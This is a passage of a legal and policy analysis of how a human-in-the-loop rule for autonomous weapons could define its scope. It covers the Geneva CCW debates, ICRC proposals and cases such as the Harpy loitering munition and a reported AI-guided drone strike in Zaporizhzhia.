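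This reply depends on the duty being light or varied, and a human-in-the-loop rule imposes one strict duty on every weapon it covers. Even so, the complaint is weaker than it looks for weapons with abilities that are not in use. If the duty is that a person must approve each attack, a sentry gun whose automatic mode stays off already complies. Its owner may have to keep records and accept inspections, but does not lose the gun. The rule constrains weapons that armed forces want to run on automatic, such as the Phalanx. That conflict is about the duty, and a narrower definition of covered weapons would hide it without resolving it.

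A more serious difficulty is that "capable" has no fixed meaning until the drafter says how much effort may go into enabling the capability. A weapon may be able to attack by itself as soon as a soldier turns a switch, only after the manufacturer unlocks a setting, or only after a week of programming. The widest reading covers almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor, while the narrowest covers only weapons already running in an autonomous mode, which turns the capability test into a use test. A sensible rule would count any mode that the armed force can turn on without new hardware or code, but that would leave open how to treat a feature that the supplier can unlock remotely.

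The Bullfrog, a gun system that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, is close to this line. JURIST presents it as an example of a fielded autonomous weapon, but the functions it lists are detecting and tracking aerial threats such as drones and automatically aiming firearms at them, not firing. If a marine must still give the command to fire, the current system is not autonomous, although it would presumably need little more software to fire on its own.

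The argument for a use test comes from the law of war. Its rules on distinguishing military targets, avoiding excessive harm to civilians and taking precautions apply to particular attacks and bind the people who plan and carry them out. The American delegate said on 1 September that any use of these weapons will necessarily be an attack to which those rules apply. Czechia, worried about missile defences and the active protection systems on vehicles, argued the day before that a classification should consider both a system's technical architecture and what people and machines each do "in a particular operational context". On this view it makes little sense to give one label to a gun that a soldier sometimes fires by hand and sometimes leaves in automatic mode.

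This is a strong argument about the duty, which has to concern what happens in an attack, but use comes too late to decide which weapons a rule covers. Pakistan's delegate made a related point about wording that focused on lethal results, under which nobody could tell whether a system belonged to the class "until after it had fired". Officials need to know whether a weapon is covered when they decide whether to buy it, review it or license its export. A pure use test would also let an army stock thousands of weapons with an untested automatic mode, since no rule would apply to them until somebody switched it on.

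Some drafters combine the design and use tests. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them. The ICRC cited experience with other weapons as a reason for caution, because states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse them. Its wording covers both a weapon built to target people and an anti-vehicle weapon that someone turns against people. The proposal would prohibit some weapons within the class without changing the capability wording of paragraph 25. The combined test seems to belong in the prohibition, because design and use help to decide what is wrong with a particular weapon, after capability has determined which weapons an official has to examine.

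### Updates and inspections

When the Harpy was new, changing what a weapon could do usually meant changing its parts, which took time and left traces. A software update can now give every sentry gun in an inventory an automatic mode overnight, without altering anything a visitor could see. The capability test gives the right answer after an update only if somebody applies it again, and a design test needs a further rule on whether an update counts as a new design. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers at the chair's online consultation in January 2026 raised a version of this problem. They pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated and wanted the text to require new training and technical support whenever one changes.

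Classification is harder when a system can change itself. The draft measures included a safeguard to keep a weapon from altering its own mission parameters without human authorisation. The chair proposed deleting the words "while active in an operational context" so that the safeguard would apply at all times. Turkey wanted the words restored. Its delegate said on 1 September that a weapon must keep some autonomy to finish its mission or defend itself when an enemy jams its communications. As an alternative, Turkey suggested that a person could authorise either the modification or "the subsequent use of the modified system". Under that wording, an officer could approve a mission for a weapon whose parameters had changed since its last test, perhaps without knowing how they had changed. Any classification an official made before the change would then be out of date.

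Even with a rule about updates, inspectors would have to find out which software a weapon is running. Under arms control treaties, they can count missiles or measure a launch tube, but a sentry gun's settings aren't visible from the outside, and its owner can change them after the inspectors leave. To be reasonably sure that a gun has no automatic mode, they would need its source code and a way to check that this code is installed on the gun. Governments are unlikely to allow that. On 4 September, Turkey asked for the record to show that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

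Actual use is no easier to verify from outside, because a drone strike looks much the same whether or not a person approved the target. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks. The evidence is in the weapon's logs, which its owner holds, and in the crew's testimony. A duty of traceability would help. The ICRC singled it out in August as one of the elements to preserve, but states removed the reference to it from the final report, according to Human Rights Watch.

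Hardware can partly solve this problem. If a gun's firing circuit runs through a physical switch that a person has to hold down, an inspector can see the switch and trace the wire. The Washington Examiner piece that called for hard-coding human control made a similar argument. An owner could still bridge the switch in an afternoon, but that would be deliberate and would leave evidence, whereas changing a setting may leave none. A rule that defines weapons by capability would also exclude such a gun, which gives manufacturers some reason to build weapons that cannot attack alone.

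### Where one system ends

All three tests depend on what counts as "the system". An air-defence unit might have a radar on a hill, a command network in a bunker and a launcher twenty kilometres away. The radar detects several aircraft, software in the network chooses one, and the launcher fires on the network's order. No single component both selects the target and fires. If each piece of equipment counts as a separate system, the unit has no autonomous weapon, although it attacks aircraft that no person has selected. An army could put any weapon outside such a definition by dividing its functions among several pieces of equipment.

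The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) addressed this by describing a system's components as "integrated", and then as "functionally integrated", the phrase in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). France explained in March that the components could be in one physical unit, held together in one place or operated remotely. Mexico considered the phrase crucial because it showed that the components need not be physically connected.

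The United States objected to the phrase "functionally integrated" on the first morning of the last session, saying it "really doesn't work for us", according to a UN (2026) transcript. It proposed "whose integrated functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage a target, which would make clear that the system as a whole performs these functions, not its individual components. Britain complained that "functionally integrated" had no understood definition. The chair replaced the phrase with "operate together" that afternoon.

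Delegations then accepted the change from "functionally integrated" to "operate together" but disagreed about how broad the new phrase was. Israel welcomed the change because it had considered the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was technically more precise and the new one broader. Pakistan accepted the new phrase on the understanding that it covers components in separate units, while Bangladesh feared that it would create uncertainty about such networked systems. South Africa liked it because it allowed for functions that a weapon performs as part of a broader set of systems.

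The choice of wording affects which parts of the air-defence unit count as one system. Sari reads the older wording as including a component only if the weapon needs it. On that reading, the network belongs to the system, because the launcher has no other source of orders, but the radar may not. If three radars feed the network and any one of them would be enough, the launcher does not strictly need any particular one, so all three would be excluded. "Operating together" avoids that odd result, but it leaves the list of components open-ended, which worried Sari.

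The system's boundary also determines when a capability appears. A launcher that has always required a human order becomes part of an autonomous weapon when engineers connect it to a network that can choose targets and order fire, even if the launcher and its software stay the same. Reviewers who examined the launcher when the army bought it would have correctly concluded that it could not select targets.

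The test in paragraph 25 is whether "a human being operating the system" intervenes, so drawing a wide boundary around the system also increases the number of people who might count as its operators. Someone who confirms that a radar blip is an aircraft is operating part of the combined system, and so is a technician who keeps the network running. If either of them counts, a government could say that a person had intervened in an attack that nobody approved. A human-in-the-loop rule with a wide boundary therefore has to name the decision that the person must make.

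## What counts as selecting a target

Selecting a target, the first of the two decisions named in the wording about offensive systems, means deciding which particular person or object to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined the term in much the same way but also let an operator select "a specific group of targets". Delegates in Geneva were still arguing about that phrase in 2026.

Sari starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to use some criteria to choose one of several candidates and set the others aside. Other acts in an attack resemble selecting and are often called that too. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to destroy rocket launchers that an enemy has hidden in a valley.

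| Act | In the valley | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a target profile | Staff store the shape and engine heat of one type of launcher | Where and when to attack, and which launcher |
| Ordering a mission | An officer sends the munition to the valley from noon until one o'clock | Which launcher in the valley |
| Detecting | The munition's camera registers a warm object on a road | What the object is |
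| Identifying | Software matches the object with the stored profile | Whether to attack this launcher or another |
| Selecting | The munition settles on the launcher beside the bridge | Whether and when to strike it |

Of the decisions that lead to an attack, only the last settles which object the weapon will attack. One test of whether a person selected the target is whether the weapon could hit a different object and still be following that person's orders. If an officer orders a munition to destroy a launcher somewhere in an area, it follows that order whether it hits the launcher in a quarry or the one beside a bridge, so the officer selected neither. If a pilot fires a missile at one aircraft and it hits another, the missile has not done what the pilot ordered, so the pilot did select a target.

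The steps can happen as one. A Harpy may find only one radar transmitting, and a match with its library of hostile signals then determines its target without any comparison between candidates. Sari still counts this as selection, but he treats mines differently because a mine applies no discriminating criteria and reacts to whatever sets it off. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a fuse that ignores a footstep and responds to a lorry is also sorting, if crudely. Still, "select" is an odd verb for a pressure fuse. The Geneva experts regarded mines as adequately covered by a separate protocol. A drafter would do better to state whether a rule covers mines than to rely on the word "select" to settle it.

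Britain once used a much stricter definition of selection. In 2018 it told the Geneva experts that a gun like the Phalanx detects targets from parameters its controller specifies but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. If selecting requires that kind of reasoning, hardly any existing weapon selects targets. Even a weapon that has shot down a missile no person had identified for it would not qualify.

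### A choice spread over several stages

Militaries select most targets in several steps. At NATO, the alliance's political body, the North Atlantic Council, must approve sets of targets before staff can list, check and rank targets within them. People have therefore done part of the selecting before any weapon is launched, even one that finds its targets on its own. Sari infers that selection is never fully automated, and that the useful question is which parts people do before they activate a weapon and which they leave to the machine.

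At one extreme, a weapon would carry out every step itself, from discovering targets to approving them. Sari considers this unrealistic for now, because a munition has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters. The usual example offered of such a weapon is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability, but the panel's account does not establish that the munition developed, checked and approved targets on board. At the other extreme, a guided bomb that flies to coordinates entered beforehand selects nothing. The Harpy, which finds the radar it attacks, lies between them.

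A scope clause limited to systems that perform the whole process of selecting a target would not cover any system. A clause that included systems performing any part of the process would cover Project Maven, which labels objects for analysts and attacks nothing. The reading that best fits a human-in-the-loop rule is that a system selects a target when it performs the last step, narrowing the candidates to a single object. On that reading, Habsora does not select a building as long as an officer makes the final choice, however heavily the officer relies on the software. Whether an officer who relies on it that heavily is still deciding is a question about what the rule requires, not which weapons it covers.

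### The duty to verify a particular object

The law of war gives a reason for drawing the line at the particular object. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must do "everything feasible" to check that its target is a military objective. Sari's argument about this duty, which he condenses in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), has three premises and a conclusion:

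1. The duty concerns the specific person or object that an attack will strike, and knowing the category is not enough.
2. To meet it, an attacker must gather information about the target, judge how reliable the information is, settle whether the law permits an attack on it, and confirm that this is the very thing the weapon will strike. Sari calls the last step individuation.
3. When a weapon selects its own target, there is no particular object to confirm at the moment of activation.
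4. The operator therefore cannot complete the duty at activation, and the weapon performs part of the verification afterwards.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is well supported. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, the object in front of a sensor may be something else, such as the ice-cream van in Sari's example. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the law in the same way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at who was targeted in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones. In *Strugar*, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial judges wanted credible intelligence about the specific target and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

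The word "feasible" weakens the conclusion somewhat. Article 57 imposes an obligation to try, and a commander whose munition has no radio link might say that nothing more was feasible after launch. Sari answers that the duty continues until the attack begins. British guidance requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting something on an approved list does not discharge the duty. This shows that a check at the start is not enough in ordinary operations, but not quite what the law requires of an army that has only munitions it cannot contact.

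The argument also does not establish that a human must be in the loop. Sari holds that people bear the legal duty but may delegate some of the verification to a machine. He sees three ways to complete the duty after activation. The system could return control to an operator, which he thinks slows the attack enough to defeat the purpose. It could perform the remaining assessments itself, although weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off the attack whenever a question arose that it could not handle. The argument helps to locate the act of selection, but requiring a person to perform that act takes a further premise, such as Vance's view that life and death decisions belong to humans.

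### Whether the commander has already selected

A commander might reply that setting the profile, area and time is already selection, and that the munition only carries out the choice. The ICRC's legal position gives this reply some support. According to the ICRC, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. The ICRC does not call this selecting, and under its own definition of autonomous weapons the user has not chosen the specific target. But its position does require the commander to make all the legal decisions when setting the profile, area and time.

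The reply is clearly right in some cases. If reliable intelligence shows only one radar in a stretch of desert, an enemy one, a commander who sends a Harpy there for twenty minutes has chosen that radar. People also don't always pick targets one at a time. An artillery officer who shells a trench chooses the trench, not the individual soldiers in it.

The reply works here because the commander knew enough to narrow the possible targets to a single object or position. The same kind of order no longer does this if the Harpy flies for six hours over a populated region, and it narrows the targets even less when the weapon recognises them by appearance. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode that learns before the strike what types of target look like and compares its camera images with what it has learned. The features it learns are proxies for the legally relevant ones. The bomb can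 therefore destroy a lorry that nobody chose, while working as designed, if the lorry looks enough like a launcher.

Sari also finds a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC agrees that classifying objects as military in advance would undercut the duty to keep validating a target, and it wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible. After activation, only the weapon can do that. Sari adds that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The ICRC has a partial answer, because it wants strict limits on target types, duration and area, which would bring a mission closer to the case of the single radar.

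The lawyers disagree about when a commander's duty is complete, but they agree that on a wide mission the machine determines which object it strikes. Without resolving that disagreement, a scope clause can therefore treat an order that specifies only a target profile, an area and a time as falling short of selection, unless the person who gave the order knew which object the machine would strike.

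### Missiles that lock on before or after launch

When a missile's seeker is locked onto one aircraft before launch, the pilot has selected the target and the missile only steers. The AMRAAM is close to this case, but at long range its own radar has to find the aircraft late in the flight, so even the standard example of a human selecting the target can include a short search by the machine.

A missile that locks on after launch has to search for its target. A warship may fire one at a frigate beyond the horizon, and the missile's seeker switches on only when it nears the frigate's expected position. Directive 3000.09 classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if their crews use procedures that maximise the probability that only targets an operator has selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A 2025 US paper, which Sari quotes, similarly describes the usual case as one in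 which the operator "anticipates" that the weapon will find the target the operator "intends to strike".

These conditions concern the crew and the surroundings, so examining the missile cannot show whether they are met. If the frigate is alone at sea, the crew has selected it. If it has turned into a busy shipping lane beside a second frigate, the same missile with the same settings may settle on either warship, or on a ferry. "Maximise" also sets no minimum, so a crew could follow the best available procedure and still face an even chance that something else would be in view. Sari describes a missile gradually becoming a weapon that selects its own targets as its operators widen the space in which the seeker may accept any member of a class.

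The capability test works for the missile as a type. If a crew can launch it to search for any ship that fits a profile, it can select targets and the rule covers it. A crew that fires it at a lone frigate whose position they have just confirmed still complies, because a person selected the target. To check this, an official would need a record of which object the crew chose, when they last observed it, and what else they expected the seeker to detect.

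### Drones that keep their lock

With early versions of the Switchblade 600, an operator sees a vehicle on video and picks it, the drone's software locks on, and the drone continues if the radio link fails. AI is ordinarily used this way in Ukraine's drone war. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes real progress in partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical when a drone attacks. The operator cannot call the drone back once the link fails, but has already chosen the vehicle, so losing the link does not by itself make the drone a system that selects targets.

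The drone's response to losing the vehicle matters more. Smoke may hide the vehicle, or it may pass behind a building while a similar one comes out on the other side. If the software then picks the closest match, the drone is selecting a target by the test applied to the launchers in the valley, because hitting either vehicle would count as success. Norway's military manual requires a force that loses sight of a person it is attacking to identify them again, and the same rule would fit here. A drone without a link cannot ask its operator, so it would have to break off. The Harpy already does something comparable when a radar stops transmitting.

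Makers may be tempted to build weapons that can replace their targets. On the SPICE-250 bomb, the user's settings determine whether it may go on to attack a secondary target. An operator who picks a first target and enables such a setting has selected only that target and, at most, described the next one. A human-in-the-loop rule should therefore cover a drone that locks onto a target but can replace it, even if it holds its first lock almost every time.

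### The drone at the petrol station

Software reportedly made the last choice in the drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The New York Times investigation relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined wreckage from this drone and others like it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Inside such drones, investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used to stay on course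 and the code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

The evidence is strong but incomplete. A drone without an antenna may just be flying a programmed route, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The code is more important evidence, but readers have to rely on Ukrainian experts for what it contained. The reporters themselves saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which published the drone study, called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

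If the account is right, whether the drone selected its target depends on what counts as the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators directed it toward a particular petrol station. If the station was the target, people selected it, and the software only chose where on the station to strike. Anti-radar missiles similarly refine their point of impact, which Sari does not count as selection. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it, although people had chosen the station.

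The second description seems better. Local authorities said the Russian tests in the area had aimed at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. The tanks and pumps on one forecourt are separate objects with different people standing near them, and the drone could have hit any that its software recognised without departing from its orders. By contrast, a missile that aims at a battle tank's turret instead of its tracks is choosing between parts of one object. A rule that says only "target" leaves this distinction to whoever applies it, and a government that prefers the first description could still say this drone was guided to a target that people had selected. The rule could instead require a person to choose among objects that an attacker could strike separately.

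The attack would have been unacceptable even if a human had chosen the tank. A petrol station in a city is a doubtful military objective whoever picks the aim point, and the drone killed people after hitting a wall it was probably not aiming at. But choosing the object to strike is still a distinct step. According to Meduza, Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no reported deaths so far.

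### Whether "identify" narrows the class

The experts in Geneva spent about two years on whether the weapons they were defining must "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. Their November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify", reasoning that selecting already includes it. That September, many delegations supported the shorter text because they thought it left fewer loopholes. Others said that identifying and selecting were distinct phases, and that merging them blurred the line between the weapons under discussion and those outside the talks. "Identify" was back in the text in December 2025 and stayed in the characterization adopted in 2026.

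The worry about loopholes comes from "and". Each verb joined by "and" is another condition, so a weapon leaves the class if a person performs any one of the functions. An army could have a technician confirm that objects on a screen are vehicles, let the software choose and attack among them, and say that the system did not identify its targets. Whether this would work depends on what "identify" means, and Sari finds at least five meanings in the Geneva record:

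- Detecting something with a sensor. On this meaning the verb adds nothing, because a weapon that selects must first detect.
- Matching an object with a target profile. This again excludes little, because a weapon that finds its own targets has to match them with something.
- Recognising the specific target that people chose beforehand. This would exclude the Harpy, which nobody has given a specific target, and leave in the class only weapons that have no choice to make.
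- Drawing up the profile before activation. People do this, so the condition would exclude every weapon.
- Classifying an object as a lawful target. No current weapon makes this judgement in the way a legal adviser does, and a government could again conclude that nothing qualifies.

"Identify" now usually means matching a potential target with a profile. The ICRC treated identification as part of selection in 2015, but in 2025 it proposed restoring "identify" with a definition along these lines. The December draft adopted the verb without the definition. It also added a sentence saying that a weapon stays in the class even if people determine the set of potential targets or their characteristics, which blocks the argument that writing the profile amounts to identifying the target. Given that sentence, "identify" probably narrows the class very little, although a government could argue otherwise.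 Sari would still drop the verb and read "select" broadly enough to include identification.

"Identify" should not be added to the phrase "offensive systems that select targets or initiate lethal force". Because the phrase joins its verbs with "or", the addition would bring the SGR-1's alarm and Project Maven's labels under a rule meant for weapons that choose whom to attack.

### "Specific group of targets"

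The exclusion in paragraph 25 for weapons whose targets people have already chosen also caused a dispute, because the June 2026 draft used the phrase "the specific target or group of targets". Some delegations feared that almost anything could be a group, and in August the chair proposed adding "specific" before "group" as well. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, shows that this did little to settle the dispute.

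The ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a specific group might still let a weapon find individual targets within a broader category, whereas a group of specific targets would mean that a person had determined each one. The chair said he had deliberately avoided this wording because, if people must determine every target, the word "group" is redundant and the text could read "specific target or targets". Mexico proposed that text, and Austria and Switzerland were open to it. Japan and South Korea agreed with the chair about the redundancy.

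The choice of wording affects which weapons fall inside the class. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds twelve military lorries travelling together, and an officer orders a loitering munition to attack that column. Under "specific group of targets", the officer has determined the group, so the munition may choose among the lorries and remain outside the class. Under the rival wording, it would be outside the class only if the officer had determined each lorry as a target. An officer who has seen all twelve could easily do this, but one who knows only that a battalion holds a village could not determine each soldier as a target, so the rival wording would keep a weapon searching for that battalion's soldiers inside the class.

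According to the UN transcript, the chair recorded on 4 September that the experts had understood a specific group to be one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category within which the system itself decides what to attack does not count, and a weapon that selects targets within one stays in the class. This closes the widest loophole, since "all enemy tanks in the valley" is a category. The understanding does not limit a formation's size or require anyone to know its members. "The tank company that our scouts saw in the valley" would count as a formation, although the munition sent against it might have the same profile, area and software as one sent against the category. Basing the distinction on what the scouts saw is reasonable if an officer records the sighting before launch. Without such a record, a government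 could describe a category as a formation after the strike.

Brazil and Ireland objected that even a genuine human choice of target becomes outdated. Ireland's delegate said that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades. A column of lorries may have scattered by evening, and one may be parked beside a clinic. Pakistan was concerned about a weapon released against a set of targets over a long period and left to determine when to strike. Brazil wanted the exclusion to take account of the moment and circumstances of an attack, and the chair responded by proposing that people must determine the target "and the moment of engagement".

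The chair's addition made the class too broad. Turkey pointed out that it turned one condition into two, so that a fire-and-forget missile would enter the class even if a person had chosen its target. Singapore noted that nobody can say in advance exactly when a torpedo will reach a moving ship. Britain, supported by Brazil, suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", while the United States preferred "the timing of the attack". India asked what it would mean to determine the circumstances of an engagement, and thought the matter belonged in the passages on limits of time and area. Bangladesh worried that the addition could instead make the class too narrow, since a commander could "determine" the moment by allowing a window of several hours.

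The chair's statement on 4 September explained the word "group" but not how long a person's selection remains valid. Brazil and Ireland had identified a real gap, but the time of impact is the wrong test, because a crew can select a ship without knowing exactly when a torpedo will reach it. A selection stops being valid when the weapon can no longer distinguish the chosen object from others like it. A rule could therefore let a selection stand only while a person or the weapon's own tracker has followed the object continuously, and require a new decision after that. The twelve lorries would remain selected while the reconnaissance drone kept them in view, but once they had scattered out of sight, the officer's order would describe only a type of lorry.

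## What counts as initiating force

The wording about offensive systems also covers a machine that initiates lethal force, even if a person chose the target. To initiate something is to start it, but an attack with a modern weapon has several possible starting points, sometimes hours apart. Four of them are plausible readings of the phrase:

- Activation: the point after which the weapon can attack without any further human action. For a munition this is usually the launch, and for a gun it is the switch to automatic mode.
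- Authorization: the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that an attack may go ahead.
- Commitment: the point after which a strike on a particular person or object will go ahead unless something interrupts it, as when a munition begins its final dive.
- Detonation: the explosion of the warhead or, for a gun, the impact of the round.

On any of these readings, a weapon initiates force if the weapon, not a person, takes the step in question. When a pilot locks an AMRAAM onto an aircraft and fires, a person has authorized the attack, activated the missile and committed it to a target, but a fuse sets off the warhead. If detonation counted as initiation, the AMRAAM would initiate lethal force, and so would an artillery shell that explodes on impact. Detonation is a poor definition of initiation because it would bring most explosive weapons under the rule.

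### The Harpy

Suppose that at 11:30 an officer approves a Harpy mission against enemy air-defence radars in a district, and a crew launches the munition at noon. At two o'clock a radar in the district starts transmitting. The munition's software matches the signal with its library of hostile radars, and the munition dives and explodes a minute later.

| Moment | Time | Who or what acts | Does the Harpy initiate force? |
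|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 11:30 | The officer | No |
| Activation | 12:00 | The launch crew | No |
| Commitment | 14:00 | The munition's software | Yes |
| Detonation | 14:01 | The fuse | Yes |

A two-hour delay is realistic. Cook writes in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019) that the Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours, during which no operator can control it. A newer model, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an account in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020).

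The case for counting activation as initiation is that the launch crew are the last people to act. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) points out that even a fully autonomous weapon is never entirely free of humans, because somebody has to program it and an operator has to decide to employ it in a particular battlespace. The same is true of every weapon. If activation counts as initiation, the Phalanx does not initiate force either, since a sailor switched it to automatic, and the "initiate lethal force" half of the wording covers almost nothing. It might cover a network that launches munitions without an order, although a government could reply that somebody had switched on the network.

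Authorization is an unreliable test of who initiated force because the result depends on what the officer approved. The officer authorized a mission against radars in the district, but nobody authorized an attack on this particular radar. A commander can also authorize an attack that never takes place, so an order alone hardly counts as force.

Commitment fits the purpose of a human-in-the-loop rule better. If no radar had transmitted that afternoon, the flight would have ended without an attack. A particular radar crew came into danger at two o'clock, when software committed the weapon to attacking their radar. Cook treats the Harpy as a human-out-of-the-loop weapon, which makes sense only if force is initiated after the launch.

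With the Harpy, commitment follows selection almost at once, and the word "select" already covers the weapon. The two steps are separate when an operator marks a lorry and tells a drone to follow it and strike once no other vehicle is near. The operator has selected the target, but the drone determines whether and when to attack, so it initiates the force. The moment of commitment is also somewhat unclear, since a Harpy abandons its dive if the radar stops transmitting. A rule could define it as the start of the final approach, which a weapon's log can record.

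The main objection to requiring a person to approve the dive is that the Harpy would need a working radio link for hours over enemy territory. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that an enemy can jam the link and that human operators may be too slow for future combat. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, agrees that operating without communications is the strongest case for autonomy, but observes that nobody can then recall a mistaken attack. This military objection is a reason for a government to reject the duty or exempt some weapons, but not a reason to say that the crew started an attack at noon on a radar that was silent until two.

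### The anti-vehicle mine

Soldiers lay an anti-vehicle mine on a road in March. People have authorized and activated the weapon, but the weight of a passing lorry sets off the fuse only in June. Commitment and detonation happen within a fraction of a second of each other. The soldiers initiate the force on the activation reading, whereas the mine does on the commitment reading.

A lorry driver who sets off a mine by driving over it has, in one sense, initiated the force. A rule that says only "a person must initiate the use of force" could therefore be satisfied by the victim. The rule has to require a decision by someone on the attacker's side. Command-detonated mines meet that requirement, because a soldier watches the road and sets off the explosion.

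The ICRC uses mines to support its view that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement on mines under the CCW, applies several rules that usually govern attacks at the moment when soldiers lay a mine. The parallel holds for legal duties, since the soldiers can check the road only while they are there. But that check does little to protect people who use the road months later. The protocol also requires measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limits how long some mines stay live. Most states still thought this too little protection against anti-personnel mines, and banned them in a separate treaty in 1997.

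If commitment counts as initiation, the rule covers weapons much older than AI, including mines. States restricted automatic contact mines at sea in 1907. Requiring a person to approve each explosion would allow only command-detonated mines and so effectively ban ordinary anti-vehicle mines, which the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit. Drafters who do not want that result have to exempt mines, as the Pentagon's directive does.

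An exemption for mines could also cover a drone that lands beside a road and explodes when a lorry passes, since it does what a mine does and an army could call it one. Limiting the exemption to munitions that cannot move once laid would keep such drones under the rule, but it would still exempt a stationary mine with a camera that picks out one type of lorry.

### Engage, apply force, trigger, initiate

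Official texts rarely use the verb "initiate" for what the weapon does. The American directive and paragraph 25 of the Geneva report use "engage", as does a 2026 US Senate bill, S.4697, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can identify, select, or engage targets". The verb takes a target as its object, so a crew that launches a Harpy towards a district where every radar is silent has not yet engaged anything. The bill's phrase "once activated" also suggests that activating a weapon is separate from engaging a target, because the weapon engages targets after it is activated.

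The ICRC explains "engage" as "apply force to". This makes it even clearer that launch is not the moment when force is initiated, but it moves that moment later, perhaps as far as detonation. A clause that covers systems that select targets *or* apply force might therefore cover every homing missile with a fuse. The ICRC's definition avoids this problem because it also requires the weapon to select the target, and the ICRC says that locking on to a predefined target does not make a weapon autonomous.

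The verb "trigger" identifies what causes a strike. In the ICRC's account, information from sensors triggers the strike, and a commander must prepare for "whoever or whatever" may do so. The verb describes a mine exactly, because it can apply to a weapon that responds to an event without deciding anything. It is less useful for stating a duty, as the lorry driver example shows.

"Initiate" is the loosest of the four verbs because its object is force or an attack, not a target, so it can also cover the launch. Usage is inconsistent. Anews writes that autonomous weapons "initiate attacks" after somebody has activated them, which means the machine does the initiating. American targeting doctrine describes both humans and AI as initiating actions. A drafter who wants to keep the verb could write "initiate an attack on a particular person or object", which excludes the launch of a munition that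 has no target yet.

### The time between decision and strike

When people make their last decision at launch, circumstances can change before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which makes a military contribution only while the army uses it to carry soldiers to the front. A soldier can gain protection from attack within seconds by surrendering or falling wounded. Tanks, radars and warships are more stable targets because they are military by nature. Brazil and Ireland raised a related concern in Geneva, that even a person's choice of a specific target goes out of date.

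Most proposals respond by limiting the mission, without requiring a human decision at the end of it. The ICRC wants to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of engagements it carries out. It would also let these weapons target only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the Geneva draft of December 2025, asked states to restrict the scale of an operation, including its target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Cook suggests using time, geography and discernment to judge whether humans have meaningful control of a weapon.

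None of these three proposals sets a figure in hours or square kilometres. Some earlier treaties were more exact. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows certain munitions that release several smaller ones, but only if they contain fewer than ten, each designed to detect and engage a single target and to destroy itself if it fails.

The number of civilian vehicles a munition could mistake for its target depends on the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. Suppose one civilian lorry that resembles the target appears each hour in every ten square kilometres of a district. A munition that searches twenty square kilometres for one hour would come across about two such lorries, while one that searches a hundred square kilometres for nine hours would come across about ninety. A rule that limited only the area or only the duration would leave much of the risk in place.

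A cap on engagements limits the total damage but does not make the first strike more accurate. A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it already meets a cap of one. The cap matters for a gun, for a drone that carries several bombs, or for a swarm if the cap applies to the swarm as a whole.

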